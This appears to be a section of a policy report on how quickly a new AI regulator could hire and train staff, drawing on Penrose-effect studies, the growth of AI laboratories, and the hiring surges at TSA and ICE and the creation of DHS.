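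The Australian Wheat Board shows how long an emergency arrangement can last. The Australian government created it in 1939, at the start of the Second World War, with power to buy the country's wheat crop. The board and the company that later replaced it kept control of bulk wheat exports until 2008. According to a history by Botterill, summarised by Kuipers and colleagues, the institution had by then changed from one rooted in farmers' shared values to a trader "prepared to sell wheat whatever it took". A scandal over its sales to Iraq under the United Nations' Oil-for-Food programme exposed the change and led to the institution's end.

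The Wheat Board's founding power outlasted both the emergency that justified it and the values that had guided its use. It lasted partly out of habit and partly because many wheat growers wanted to keep the export monopoly, which fits Stinchcombe's point that people who benefit from an old form defend it. A lasting emergency power is slightly different, though, from an internal routine that hurried staff made up.

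Calling an early rule temporary may not be enough to prevent this. Boin and colleagues found no significant link between how long a New Deal body lasted and whether it had a sunset clause, which sets a date for closure. A temporary rule could also persist if renewing it is easier than replacing it. A regulator would be better protected if its founders tried out each important procedure on a few real cases before teaching it to a large intake of staff, even though this would delay some hiring.

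## What fast-growing companies show

Penrose's claim that fast growth in one period slows growth in the next is easier to test on companies than on agencies, because there are far more companies and many publish their staff numbers. Researchers usually compare a company's growth in two consecutive periods and look for signs that a shortage of managers' time slowed growth in the second. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent frontier AI laboratories, are more extreme cases of fast growth. They have more than doubled their staff each year on average since 2023, and they hire from the same small pool of specialists that an AI regulator would need.

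### Tests of the Penrose effect

In 2007, Tan and Mahoney listed six tests of the effect and described the evidence as "supportive, but not robust". The earliest, by Shen in 1970, compared the growth of individual plants in consecutive periods. The effect was stronger for some kinds of expansion than for others. Two of the tests, by Thompson and by Shane, found that US companies grew faster by franchising than by opening their own branches, probably because franchising takes up less of head office's time.

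Tan and Mahoney's 2005 study of Japanese companies in the United States linked the Penrose effect to highly international business, strong unions and know-how that is hard to write down. The 2007 paper examined what protects a company from the effect. It began with 324 manufacturing investments made between 1978 and 1990, of which 118 had complete data, and compared staff growth from the first to the fourth year with growth from the fourth to the seventh.

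Staff numbers rose by 186 per cent on average in the first period and 47 per cent in the second. That drop alone proves little, because the subsidiaries started small. Penrose's theory predicts that the subsidiaries that grew most at first would grow least afterwards, but the correlation between the two growth rates was slightly positive, at 0.17, and just short of statistical significance.

The Penrose effect appeared only under certain conditions, such as when head office had sent few experienced staff. Suppose one subsidiary grew by 100 percentage points more than another in the first period. Tan and Mahoney's estimates imply that, if neither had any such expatriates, the faster-growing one would have grown by about 3 points less than the other in the second period. If expatriates had made up 24 per cent of staff in both, it would have grown by about 13 points more. These differences are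 small, and the expatriate result weakened when Tan and Mahoney tested all their conditions together.

Hutzschenreuter and Horstkotte (2012), in *Managerial services and complexity in a firm's expansion process*, used a longer record, following 91 large German companies between 1985 and 2007. They counted 5,848 "expansion steps", meaning new majority stakes in subsidiaries. They compared each company with itself at other times, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies.

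Companies that entered unfamiliar industries or culturally distant countries in one three-year period expanded more slowly in the next. An increase of one standard deviation in either kind of unfamiliarity cut the later growth rate by about a tenth, for example from 20 per cent to 18. The number of earlier expansions also seemed to slow growth, but this effect was no longer significant once the study accounted for how unfamiliar they were. If agencies are similar, a regulator could take on more cases of a kind it already handles more easily than it could take on a new duty.

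The same study found that companies grew faster after adding top managers, and when their top managers had served together for longer. Each extra year of shared service raised the later growth rate by about 8.5 per cent of its value. But the study counted subsidiaries instead of employees, so it is better evidence about whether top managers have time to plan expansion than about whether experienced staff have time to train recruits. Adding its measures of management and novelty also raised the share of variation in growth explained only from 20 to 23.4 per cent.

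*How does top management team composition matter for continual growth?* (Chen, Kang and Butler, 2018) studied listed Taiwanese manufacturers and found the Penrose effect most likely in those whose top managers had similar education, specialities and lengths of service. This is in some tension with the German result, since managers who have all served together for a long time also have similar lengths of service. Perhaps the best team has a core of people who know one another and a few who joined recently. An agency that takes all its founders from one older regulator would have the core but lack the newcomers.

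### Why the evidence is not robust

Fast growth is partly luck. A company may hire heavily for an unusually good year and then have no reason to keep hiring. Its growth will then slow, even if its managers had plenty of time. This regression to the mean can make the Penrose effect seem stronger than it is.

Luck may explain Tan and Mahoney's finding that fast growth tended to precede slow growth in industries with unpredictable output. They thought managers in those industries had less time to teach, but such industries also have more unusually good years followed by ordinary ones. The result for expatriates is harder to explain by luck, though companies that sent more staff may have been more committed to the American market.

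The German study has a related problem with its arithmetic. A company with 10 subsidiaries that adds 10 in each of two periods grows by 100 per cent and then 50 per cent, although its managers handled just as much expansion in the second period. Hutzschenreuter and Horstkotte controlled for the number of earlier steps, which should remove some of this distortion but perhaps not all.

Survivorship has the opposite effect. A company that grows too fast and collapses has no growth rate in the second period, so it drops out of the comparison, and the remaining companies make fast growth look safer than it was. Tan and Mahoney needed staff numbers seven years after entry, which a subsidiary that had closed probably couldn't provide. The German study included companies that later disappeared, and those it included were similar in size and performance to those it left out. But it required seven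 consecutive years of data, and every company had already been valuable enough to join a leading stock index.

When a company stops growing, it is difficult to tell whether the limit was its management or demand, because it may have reached most of its likely customers. Tan and Mahoney accounted for each industry's growth, but that doesn't measure demand for a single company's products. A regulator's statute determines its workload, so a lack of customers wouldn't slow its hiring, although limited funding might.

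Together, these studies make it plausible that the number of experienced managers limits how fast a company can grow, especially when the work is unfamiliar. They don't measure how many recruits one experienced person can train in a year, so we can't use them to set *k* in the growth formula.

### How fast the laboratories have grown

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the best documented of the laboratories because it had to publish a registration statement before selling shares to the public. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, the statement reported about 940 staff at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026.

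Figures for the other laboratories come from the press. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* gives 2023 staff numbers for Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a smaller developer of language models. OpenAI's latest figure, 4,500 in March 2026, comes from The Indian Express's *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, which cites two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. The growth rates below are calculated from these counts and annualized where the period is not one year.

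| Laboratory | Period | Staff | Yearly growth | Origin of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start to end of 2023 | 85 to 300 | about 250% | Press |
| Anthropic | End of 2023 to end of 2024 | 300 to 940 | about 210% | Press, then company |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 to September 2026 | 940 to 5,300 | about 170% | Company |
| OpenAI | February to end of 2023 | 375 to 770 | about 140% | Press |
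| OpenAI | End of 2023 to March 2026 | 770 to 4,500 | about 120% | Press |
| Cohere | Start to end of 2023 | 150 to 275 | about 80% | Press |

OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. That would mean a net gain of about 12 people a day from March, or a yearly growth rate of just over 100 per cent.

The press figures are rough. Palazzolo (2026), in *Anthropic*, put the company's staff at around 3,000 in May 2026. A month later, Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, estimated 4,747 in *How many employees does Anthropic have?* It also estimated 617 employees for 2023, about twice the press figure. If that estimate is right, Anthropic grew by only about 50 per cent in 2024. Press reports can also be out of date. In May 2025, The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported more than 800 employees, fewer than Anthropic had at the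 end of 2024 by the company's own count. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these companies, warns that a newly reported staff count may be months old.

Anthropic's figures show no sign of a Penrose slowdown. The company said its headcount grew by about 170 per cent in the year to September 2026, which implies roughly 1,960 employees a year earlier. Headcount had grown at almost the same annual rate in the preceding nine months. Lack of money was not a constraint, since the company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

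Growth of 170 per cent in a year makes it unlikely that everyone was fully trained. If 10 per cent of staff left during the year, each person who stayed would have had to fully train two newcomers by the end of it. If each newcomer took up a quarter of a trained person's time, as in the earlier examples, experienced staff would have spent half their time teaching. More likely, many recruits needed less teaching because they had done similar work elsewhere, and many of the 5,300 staff, at least 63 per cent of whom had joined within the past year, were still learning.

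Headcount figures also don't separate specialists from other new staff, so a laboratory can double in size without doubling the number of people who could evaluate a dangerous model. OpenAI planned to put most of its 2026 recruits into product development, engineering, research and sales, and wanted more people to help business customers use its tools.

Headcount understates growth in another respect. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. The average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. These are the company's own figures, and more code doesn't mean proportionately more useful work, but the amount of work Anthropic can do may still have grown faster than its staff. A regulator could use similar tools for some of its work,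 though it would need people who can check the results.

### Signs of strain

There is little public evidence that fast hiring has damaged the laboratories. OpenAI did reorganise abruptly in December 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly declared a "code red", paused projects outside the core business and moved teams to improve ChatGPT. The News International's *From AI layoffs to hiring frenzy* reports that Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, also told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on three projects. Too many side projects could result from growing too fast, but the reports attribute the code red to competition from Google.

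Anthropic warns in its registration statement that AI-assisted research could improve its models faster than it can develop safety measures for them, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*. The warning is about the pace of research and a possible future failure, and isn't an admission that rapid hiring has already caused a security lapse.

Staff turnover appears to be low at Anthropic. Andrew Benson, whose firm Hill.com tracks shares in private companies, told CNN that very few people leave because they know how much they would lose, according to Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*. He gave no rate. Employees may therefore stay in a badly run team that they would have left at an employer without valuable shares.

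A company can also hide the strain of fast growth more easily than an agency can. No public auditor checks whether a laboratory trained its new staff properly. A registration statement has to describe risks to investors, but it may leave out hurried evaluations and overworked managers. The small number of documented problems is therefore weak evidence that few occurred.

### Why a laboratory can outgrow a regulator

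A laboratory can pay its staff in shares. Anthropic's personnel cost $1.711 billion in its most recent reported quarter, and TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that nearly two-thirds of that was stock. Staff costs at OpenAI's UK arm averaged about £2.3 million for each of its 110 employees in 2025, mostly in salaries and share awards, according to company accounts cited in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). Part of that average is the accounting value of shares, which can differ greatly from what an employee eventually receives.

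Shares attract recruits and also slow departures, because staff usually receive them in stages and lose the rest if they leave. In the growth formula, this lowers *a*, the fraction of trained people who leave, so more teachers stay in the company. A regulator can't offer shares in itself, and special salaries would close only part of the gap in pay.

Anthropic's hold on its staff may loosen now that it has sold shares to the public. Under its rules, eligible employees can sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading and a further 35 per cent after the company publishes its 2026 results. Some of them could then afford to work for a government, though a regulator would probably require them to sell any remaining shares in companies they would oversee.

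A company can also correct a hiring mistake more easily. A US laboratory can generally dismiss a poor recruit without a long procedure, so it can take a chance on someone with an unusual background. An agency can dismiss people this easily mainly during probation. After that, removing someone may take months of a manager's time, so the agency has good reason to choose recruits more slowly.

An AI lab can recruit through personal contacts without advertising the job. All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and several other former OpenAI employees hold senior positions there, so some of them already knew how to work together. A regulator that must hold an open competition can encourage former colleagues to apply but can't promise to hire them together.

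Most laboratory posts also need no government clearance, so recruits can start sooner and foreign citizens can fill them. And a laboratory can choose its tasks. OpenAI could drop its side projects when it wanted people elsewhere, but a regulator with a legal duty to inspect every frontier model can't skip inspections even if its new staff aren't ready. The regulator could ask the legislature to phase in its duties, which would give it a little of the same freedom.

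### What the benchmark can and cannot tell a regulator

The laboratories' record is still relevant because they and a regulator need many of the same people. Anthropic added about 3,300 employees in the year to September 2026, and OpenAI planned to add 3,500 in a little over nine months. A regulator looking for 200 technical staff would be hiring about 3 per cent as many people as the two companies combined, although many of the companies' new jobs would not suit a model evaluator. Its main difficulty would be persuading the right people to join. A slowdown might help if the laboratories cut hiring, but they might instead move staff into safety work and compete harder for evaluators.

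Both also have to train the people they hire. Someone who has tested models at a laboratory could begin technical work at a regulator quickly but would still have to learn its legal powers and how to write findings that stand up in court. Someone from an older regulator would need technical training instead. Pairing them could save experienced staff some teaching time if the regulator hired roughly equal numbers of each.

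The laboratories' growth rates are a poor guide to what a regulator should expect, because they come from companies that succeeded. Anthropic could keep hiring because its revenue grew by about 1,200 per cent in the year to September 2026. The Information's figures for 2023 come from an article about a hiring boom, which was unlikely to include a company that had stopped growing. All four companies whose headcounts it reported had grown by at least 80 per cent.

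Suppose 20 start-ups try to triple their staff in a year, and only four do so without losing control of their work. Someone who later studies only those four may conclude that tripling is manageable, although the chance of success was one in five. Investors can accept those odds because they can back several companies and profit from the few successes. A government usually founds one regulator and can't replace it with a more successful rival a year later. Anthropic's rate of 170 per cent, reached with exceptional pay and few restrictions on hiring, is therefore closer to an upper limit for a public agency than to a target.

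## Mass hiring for standardised jobs: airport screeners and immigration officers

Government agencies can't pay staff in shares, but for some jobs they have hired faster than any AI laboratory. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) hired more than 56,000 airport screeners in its first 13 months. In 2025 and 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people in the United States unlawfully, hired thousands of officers. Both agencies were filling standardised jobs, had plenty of money and attracted far more applicants than they needed. TSA started with almost nobody, while ICE already had experienced officers, managers and a training course.

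### TSA's first year

President George W. Bush signed the law that created TSA on 19 November 2001. The law gave the agency one year to replace privately employed passenger screeners with federal employees at every commercial airport, and until the end of 2002 to staff baggage screening. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls* (2005), TSA began with 12 employees and had hired 56,267 screeners by 31 December 2002.

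TSA relied heavily on secondees, people lent by government agencies and private companies. They formed working groups for the law's requirements, and most groups reported to one or more of the original 12 employees. The groups' coordinators met regularly, but TSA had no overall plan to connect their work. It set up a central management team only in June 2002, under a secondee from industry, when about six months remained. Many of the senior secondees had run large private operations but had little or no experience of federal contracting.

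Government Executive's *Security Sweep* explains that the law also freed TSA from ordinary federal hiring rules, so the agency could copy private employers. Its leaders decided early on to meet the deadline whatever happened, and staff often worked 16 hours a day, seven days a week. They gave the recruiting to NCS Pearson, a company with testing centres around the country. The ceiling on its contract was $104 million in February 2002 and eventually rose to $741 million.

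### Why recruitment cost seven times the estimate

TSA invited bids to recruit airport screeners in January 2002 without knowing how many it needed. It told bidders to assume between 28,000 and "50,000 plus", and their prices varied widely. NCS Pearson proposed to hire 30,000 people over 32 weeks, using its existing centres, and expected to test about 35,000 applicants to find them. Because so much was undecided, TSA couldn't negotiate a fixed price. It agreed to pay for hours worked, which left the government with most of the risk and made close supervision essential.

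Within a month, TSA changed the plan and told NCS Pearson to open temporary testing centres. It wanted centres within two hours' drive of applicants' local airports, and it doubted that the company's own centres had enough capacity. NCS Pearson eventually opened about 150 temporary centres. TSA later acknowledged that it had not compared the costs and benefits of opening them.

NCS Pearson then had to wait for TSA to tell it when each airport would change over and how many screeners the airport would need. TSA couldn't decide either until it had redesigned the checkpoints and determined how much screening equipment to install. The totals from its staffing models kept changing, ranging from 60,000 to 90,000. On 14 June, TSA issued a schedule and set the staffing requirement at about 58,000, plus a reserve of approved applicants. The company now had about 13 weeks to find 129,000 qualified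 people, or roughly 9,900 a week, compared with fewer than 1,000 a week in its original plan.

The schedule kept changing after June. Dates slipped by about a month on average, and TSA raised its requirements at larger airports by 18 per cent while cutting them at smaller ones by 56 per cent. NCS Pearson sometimes had only a few days to find a building with enough space and a fast data connection. One site it chose was a resort hotel in Telluride, Colorado, and newspapers and two senators later criticised the choice. The company's agent had looked at 13 hotels in four towns, but most couldn't provide the rooms for long enough, and many couldn't install the data line in time. The company invoiced about $1.7 million for the site, where TSA found 51 screeners.

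Few people at TSA could supervise this work. When the agency signed the contract, it had one contracting officer, who was also responsible for many other large contracts. By June its acquisition office had 13 employees, which the inspector general still considered too few. TSA knew in April that the cost might reach $542 million, but its managers told NCS Pearson to carry on without approved funds. The contracting officer did not formally approve the change of plan until September.

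The Defense Contract Audit Agency later found inadequate records for $298 million of expenses and couldn't determine whether the total was reasonable. TSA settled at $741 million in December 2004, $144 million less than the company had billed. By the following month, its acquisition office had 73 contracting staff. The case supports Penrose's argument about managers, even though TSA met its hiring target. A contractor could supply thousands of temporary workers, but TSA's own staff still had to check the bills and decide what those workers should do.

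The contract's total price rose mainly because the company tested more than nine times as many applicants as it had planned, so poor supervision doesn't explain the whole increase. TSA wanted over four times as many qualified applicants as originally planned, and a much higher proportion failed than the company had expected. The price per applicant fell, from about $3,000 for each one the company expected to test under the original contract to about $2,300 for each of the 328,000 it did test.

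This calculation is rough, since the contract covered other personnel services and testing so many people should have brought savings. The DHS Office of Inspector General could not estimate what recruitment would have cost at the existing centres, but noted that the larger staffing requirement would have raised costs anyway. A firm number in January would have produced more realistic bids and given the company more time, but recruiting 56,000 screeners would still have cost more than $104 million.

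### From 1.7 million applications to 56,000 screeners

Recruiters held 89 job fairs and advertised online, and TSA encouraged local news coverage of the vacancies. By November 2002 it had received 1.7 million applications. The table combines Government Executive's account of what happened to those applications with the inspector general's count of screeners hired.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Applied | 1.7 million |
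| Passed the first review and received a test date | 418,908 |
| Completed the tests | 328,051 |
| Qualified | 129,120 |
| Accepted a job offer | 61,292 |
| Joined the reserve pool | 66,219 |
| Hired as screeners by 31 December 2002 | 56,267 |

Press reports that TSA hired 61,000 people appear to count accepted offers. The inspector general counted screeners actually hired, about 5,000 fewer. Offers depended on background checks, and about 2 per cent of people who received an offer later failed training. The rest of the difference is probably mostly people who withdrew, but it may also include some of the 2,400 managers and office staff TSA had asked NCS Pearson to recruit.

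TSA met its deadline even though only one applicant in 13 qualified. Applicants took tests of English, object recognition, hearing and vision, and carried boxes repeatedly for at least 45 minutes. Only 15 per cent of the private companies' existing screeners passed. But a small standards body had written the tests and job descriptions in a month, and an industrial psychologist on the project said six months was normal in the public sector. Some applicants complained that one centre had rejected them and another had not.

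The reserve pool was larger than the workforce TSA had hired. It made recruitment more expensive, but it let the agency replace people who left without starting a new search. An AI regulator couldn't easily copy this. If it rejected applicants at the same rate, it would need 2,600 of them to fill 200 evaluator posts, and scarce specialists would have to judge many of them. Good candidates would also be unlikely to wait in a reserve pool while companies offered them jobs.

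### How TSA trained so many people

TSA hired the defence company Lockheed Martin to run its courses and send the new screeners to airports. The law required 40 hours of classroom training, and Lockheed provided 44. Screeners then did 65 hours of supervised work at an airport, so the whole course took less than three weeks full-time.

TSA had begun by training a mobile force, starting with 300 people in Oklahoma City in March 2002. These trainers moved from airport to airport, supervising local recruits. Government Executive reports that 2,000 on-the-job trainers took part, supported by about 1,000 temporary classroom instructors. That is about 30 recruits for every on-the-job trainer in less than a year, whereas the main examples of the growth formula assumed at most one newcomer for each trained person. The comparison isn't exact, because the trainers were not the whole trained workforce,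 but the difference is large. TSA could send each trainer on to another airport because recruits needed little of the trainer's time.

Paying new staff was also difficult. A government payroll centre had to enter data for 30,000 new screeners in August and September 2002. Its computers at first couldn't communicate with NCS Pearson's, and temporary workers retyped attendance records. About 2 per cent of TSA screeners, more than a thousand people, were paid late or incorrectly. At the same error rate, a small regulator would have only a few cases and could handle them individually.

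About 10 per cent of TSA's screeners had left by early 2003, and the agency expected annual turnover of 25 per cent. Turnover among the private companies' screeners had averaged 105 per cent, which investigators blamed on low pay and poor training. TSA paid more, which could explain the improvement even if fast hiring did some harm. At 25 per cent turnover, TSA would still need to hire about 14,000 people a year to keep its headcount steady.

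The low failure rate in training is harder to interpret, because it could reflect good recruits or easy standards. Neither the failure rate nor turnover measures how often screeners noticed a weapon. To judge whether TSA had improved security, an investigator would need to test the old and new workforces in the same way, with the same hidden objects.

### How many officers ICE hired

ICE had to expand an existing workforce. In July 2025, Congress provided $8 billion for ICE hiring, and the agency set out to add 10,000 officers within a year. It offered $50,000 signing bonuses, expanded help with student loans and removed age limits. It also received direct-hire authority, which let it skip some of the usual federal hiring steps. In January 2026, ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, announced that the agency had hired 12,000 people in about four months from more than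 220,000 applicants. Government Executive's *ICE more than doubled its workforce in 2025* (2026) reports that, by the department's figures, the number of officers and agents rose from 10,000 to 22,000.

Published figures on ICE's growth conflict. Michigan Public (2025) reported that ICE had just over 20,000 employees when the Trump administration began, about 6,000 of them in enforcement and removal. NOTUS's *New Federal Workforce Database Contradicts Noem's Claim of 12,000 New ICE Agents* compared Noem's announcement with personnel data that OPM published the same week. *ICE Plans 5,000 New Hires to Help With Deportation Drive* (Berzon and Aleaziz, 2026) reported that by July 2026 ICE had about 8,000 more employees than when President Trump took office.

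Figures in an inspector general's report of 2 December 2026 imply that ICE had about 9,800 active deportation officers. CBS News' *ICE weakened training requirements for new recruits as it ramped up hiring* gives the report's numbers of recruits from two kinds of training and the percentage of the active workforce each group made up. Both pairs of figures give roughly the same total.

| Who gives the figure | Group | Number |
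|---|---|---|
| Michigan Public | All employees at the start of the administration | Just over 20,000 |
| Michigan Public | Enforcement and removal staff at the start | About 6,000 |
| Government Executive, from the department | Officers and agents, January 2026 | 22,000, up from 10,000 |
| NOTUS, from OPM data | Employees hired and lost, data published January 2026 | 7,114 hired, 1,746 lost |
| Berzon and Aleaziz | All employees, July 2026 | 29,000 |
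| CBS News, by calculation | Active deportation officers, mid-2026 | About 9,800 |

The 12,000 therefore can't be the increase in deportation officers. The starting figure of 10,000 is too high for deportation officers alone and too low for all ICE employees, so it may also include criminal investigators. IBTimes UK's *12,000 New ICE Agents in Line for Deployment* described the new hires as agents, officers and legal staff. But OPM's data showed only 7,114 hires of any kind. Perhaps the department counted people who had accepted offers but not yet started, as the press did with TSA. ICE did not answer NOTUS's questions about the difference.

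According to the personnel figures, ICE grew by about 38 per cent in 18 months, or 24 per cent a year. The number of deportation officers rose by about 3,800, or roughly 40 per cent a year, if the starting figure counts the same jobs. Both rates are far below the 120 per cent the department announced.

### Shorter training and too few coaches

Before August 2025, ICE recruits without police experience took a course of about 72 days. ICE cut it to 47 days in August and 42 in September, according to Latin Times, which drew on records obtained by the Washington Post. ABC News' *ICE loosened training standards for thousands of officers, internal watchdog finds* (2026) reports the inspector general's finding that in-person instruction fell from 543 hours to 297.5. The Daily Beast's *Trump's 'Catastrophic' ICE Hiring Spree Disaster Exposed* adds that firearms training fell from 74 hours to 38 and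 training in officers' legal authority from 32 hours to 14.

Between August 2025 and July 2026, 2,253 officers graduated from shortened courses. Another 3,516 with previous law enforcement experience completed an online course instead of 29 days of in-person training. They could study at their own pace and retake exams as often as they liked. Mother Jones' *ICE deployed recruits after a few hours of online training* (2026) reports that over half took less than a week. Auditors examined completion times for 997 of these recruits and found that five had finished in under two hours. One recruit took an exam 32 times over three days before passing.

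The inspector general's criticism would stand without the five fastest recruits, who are extreme cases. The auditors found no evidence that ICE had analysed the likely effects before cutting its requirements, and no clear reason for the changes. Officials told them that the deputy director at the time had ordered the cuts, with strong support from Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem. ICE may have had good reasons to shorten the course, but without a record of them the auditors couldn't check whether it had removed repetition or essential teaching.

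ICE told CNN (2026) that it had "streamlined training to cut redundancy" and used new technology without dropping basic subjects. It also said that most new officers had law enforcement experience. The later figures support this, since about 61 per cent of the graduates took the online course for experienced recruits. Former police officers already know how to make an arrest, but they may know much less about immigration law, and ICE had previously thought they needed 29 days in a classroom.

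ICE also said training continued on the job, with mentors. This was a reasonable way to make up for a shorter course, but the field offices often couldn't provide it. Police1's *Internal DHS audit finds expedited training during ICE hiring surge* reports that 84 per cent of field offices did not carry out the programme properly, and some offered no on-the-job training. The inspector general blamed "high operational demand and too few qualified coaches". In a survey of 44 field managers and supervisors, 38 rated the programme 5 out of 10 or lower.

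Coaches were scarce because graduates of the short and online courses made up nearly 60 per cent of active deportation officers, which left about 4,000 others to coach some 5,800 newcomers. If each newcomer took up a quarter of an experienced officer's time for a year, coaching would have occupied more than a third of the other officers' time. Some graduates have probably left, and former police officers may have needed less help, so the burden was perhaps lighter. But ICE was also demanding more arrests from its experienced officers while it needed them to teach. This is unusually direct evidence of a limit on managerial absorptive capacity.

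The expansion also reduced training for agencies that weren't growing. The Federal Law Enforcement Training Center, which serves more than 75 agencies, sharply reduced its work for other agencies to make room for ICE recruits, Government Executive reported.

In May 2026, officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the longer, 72-day course would return because the hiring surge was complete. It resumed for classes starting from 1 July. ICE promised follow-on training for officers who had taken the short course, but the inspector general found that this was an optional one-week course on criminal arrests. In its December response, ICE accepted all four of the inspector general's recommendations, including mandatory follow-on training, and said that all graduates of the short course would attend.

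### Vetting after hiring

ICE also let some recruits start work before it had finished vetting them. *Trump's Push to Hire 12,000 ICE Officers 'Weakened Readiness'* (Hanson, 2026) reports that a manager who oversaw background checks warned in 2025 that the agency was hiring recruits before completing the most basic vetting, in breach of federal rules. In April 2026 the Associated Press reviewed public records for more than 40 new officers and found that some had debts, court cases or troubled work histories, and that some had started before their checks were finished. A review of about 40 officers doesn't show how common such problems were among the thousands hired.

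Nearly 7,500 people were still waiting for full background checks in September 2026, two people familiar with the process told Berzon and Aleaziz. That is equal to about a quarter of ICE's July headcount. They could start work on a limited basis before their checks were finished, which is not unusual, but the number waiting was far above normal. By the spring, ICE had already removed hundreds of recruits from the previous year's intake.

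Contractors help with the checks, but federal employees must review the results and decide whether each person can stay. ICE could therefore pay for more investigations and still have too few employees to make the decisions. It was also trying to finish the checks while recruits were still on probation. If a check takes longer than probation, the agency may have to choose between keeping an unsuitable officer and using a much slower dismissal process.

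By October 2026, ICE was losing staff at a record rate, and thousands of recent recruits had resigned or lost their jobs soon after joining, according to Raw Story's *ICE bleeding staff at record rate as firings and resignations soar* (2026). Each of these recruits had taken up places on courses and colleagues' time. ICE was preparing to hire another 5,000 people by the end of the year, and one person familiar with the plans said the standards would be stricter. The department said the new hiring was unrelated to departures.

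### Measuring the cost of inexperience

The audits document weaker preparation of ICE officers more clearly than the effects of that preparation. Mother Jones linked shootings by federal agents to poor training and quoted a criminal justice professor who doubted that the officers had been well trained. But the officer who fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026 had served in the Border Patrol and then ICE since 2007, according to NOTUS, so his case can't show the effects of the shorter course. A fair test would compare complaints, injuries and unlawful arrests among officers who did similar work but had long or short training.

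Harm from hurried hiring can also take years to appear. The Border Patrol grew from about 12,300 agents in fiscal 2006 to 20,100 in fiscal 2009, or roughly 18 per cent a year. Daniel Altman, who later oversaw internal investigations at its parent agency, told Berzon and Aleaziz that excessive force and other misconduct tend to increase over time when an agency hires unsuitable people. His view is based on experience and doesn't separate the effects of fast hiring from those of harder assignments, but it suggests that an agency shouldn't judge a hiring surge only by its first year.

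The department had considered these training problems before. In 2017, President Trump ordered it to hire 5,000 more Border Patrol agents and 10,000 more immigration officers. The DHS Office of Inspector General warned in *Management Alert* (2018) that ICE's training model needed further evaluation, but ICE rejected its recommendation. Later that year, the office's *DHS Training Needs for Hiring 15,000 Border Patrol Agents and Immigration Officers* (2018) made three recommendations for improving training, and the department agreed with them. ICE's staffing stayed flat during Trump's first term, so the planned expansion never tested its training.

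Schools offer a better measure of how much inexperience harms performance, because pupils take the same tests whoever teaches them. In 1996, California began paying schools to reduce classes in the first years of primary school from about 30 pupils to 20, so schools across the state suddenly needed many more teachers. Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin, in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement* (2009), used year-to-year differences in class size to separate the benefit of smaller classes from the effect of changes in teaching staff.

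They found that smaller classes raised results in mathematics and reading. But the programme also increased the proportion of teachers who had neither experience nor full certification, which reduced the gain, most of all in schools with many poor and minority pupils. Teaching requires more judgement than airport screening, so the size of the effect wouldn't carry over to TSA, or directly to a regulator. But the method would still apply. A regulator could give new and experienced evaluators the same test cases, with known problems hidden in them, and compare how many each group found.

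### What a deadline puts under pressure

TSA and ICE could hire quickly because they had many applicants for jobs they believed could be taught in a short, common course. An AI regulator might do the same for clerical and support posts, on a much smaller scale. Its evaluators would need longer training, and fewer people could teach them, so ICE's shortage of coaches is probably more relevant to the regulator than TSA's success.

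Under pressure to meet their targets, TSA let costs rise, while ICE weakened training and vetting. Spending more was the easiest option for TSA because the law set a deadline and a minimum number of classroom hours, and its leaders wanted high standards of security and service. ICE had billions of dollars from Congress, but its senior officials could shorten courses without written guidance and let recruits start before full checks.

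A legislature that sets a deadline for an AI regulator could therefore write minimum training and vetting standards into the same law. It would also need to say which duties the regulator may postpone if it can't find enough people who meet those standards. Otherwise the regulator's managers would have to choose between missing the deadline and certifying evaluators who weren't ready.

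## Merging existing agencies: the Department of Homeland Security

TSA had only just finished hiring its screeners when Congress moved it into a new department. The Homeland Security Act, which became law in November 2002, combined 22 federal bodies, with an estimated 170,000 employees in total, into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Most of the staff already knew their jobs, such as inspecting cargo, guarding the President or planning for hurricanes. But the department didn't yet have a headquarters that could run them as one organisation.

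Headcount grew slowly after the merger. The department had more than 200,000 staff in 2012, according to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2012), an audit of staff morale. That implies growth of about 2 per cent a year, slow enough for experienced staff to train the new hires easily. Managers' main difficulty was combining the merged agencies.

### Sixty days to open

Moore's *Creation of DHS, intelligence office a 'cautionary tale'* describes a 2011 review by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. The "intelligence office" in the title is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies and is separate from DHS's own intelligence office.

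Congress gave DHS 60 days to start operating. Ron Sanders, a Booz Allen adviser who contributed to the review, said the government had to draw the department's leaders from people who already held posts elsewhere in the executive branch. This saved time, but many of them had to learn to work together while opening the department. The review found that leaders of such reorganisations sometimes neglect management, and that this was especially true at DHS and the national intelligence office. DHS also had to answer to 88 congressional committees and subcommittees, probably in part because its component agencies kept their old overseers.

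A merger can reduce output even if nobody leaves. GAO's *Major Management Challenges and Program Risks* (2003), published the month the department was founded, warned that productivity usually falls at first after large company mergers, because managers concentrate on urgent integration problems and employees worry about their place in the new organisation. GAO didn't estimate the loss for DHS, but a 5 per cent fall lasting a year would have equalled a year's work by 8,500 people.

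### More than 20 years on the High-Risk List

In January 2003 GAO put the department's creation on its High-Risk List of federal activities that are vulnerable to waste, fraud or mismanagement, or that need major reform. GAO reasoned that the merger was large and complex, that many of the components already had serious problems, and that failure could endanger the country. It also estimated that successful transformations of large organisations can take five to seven years.

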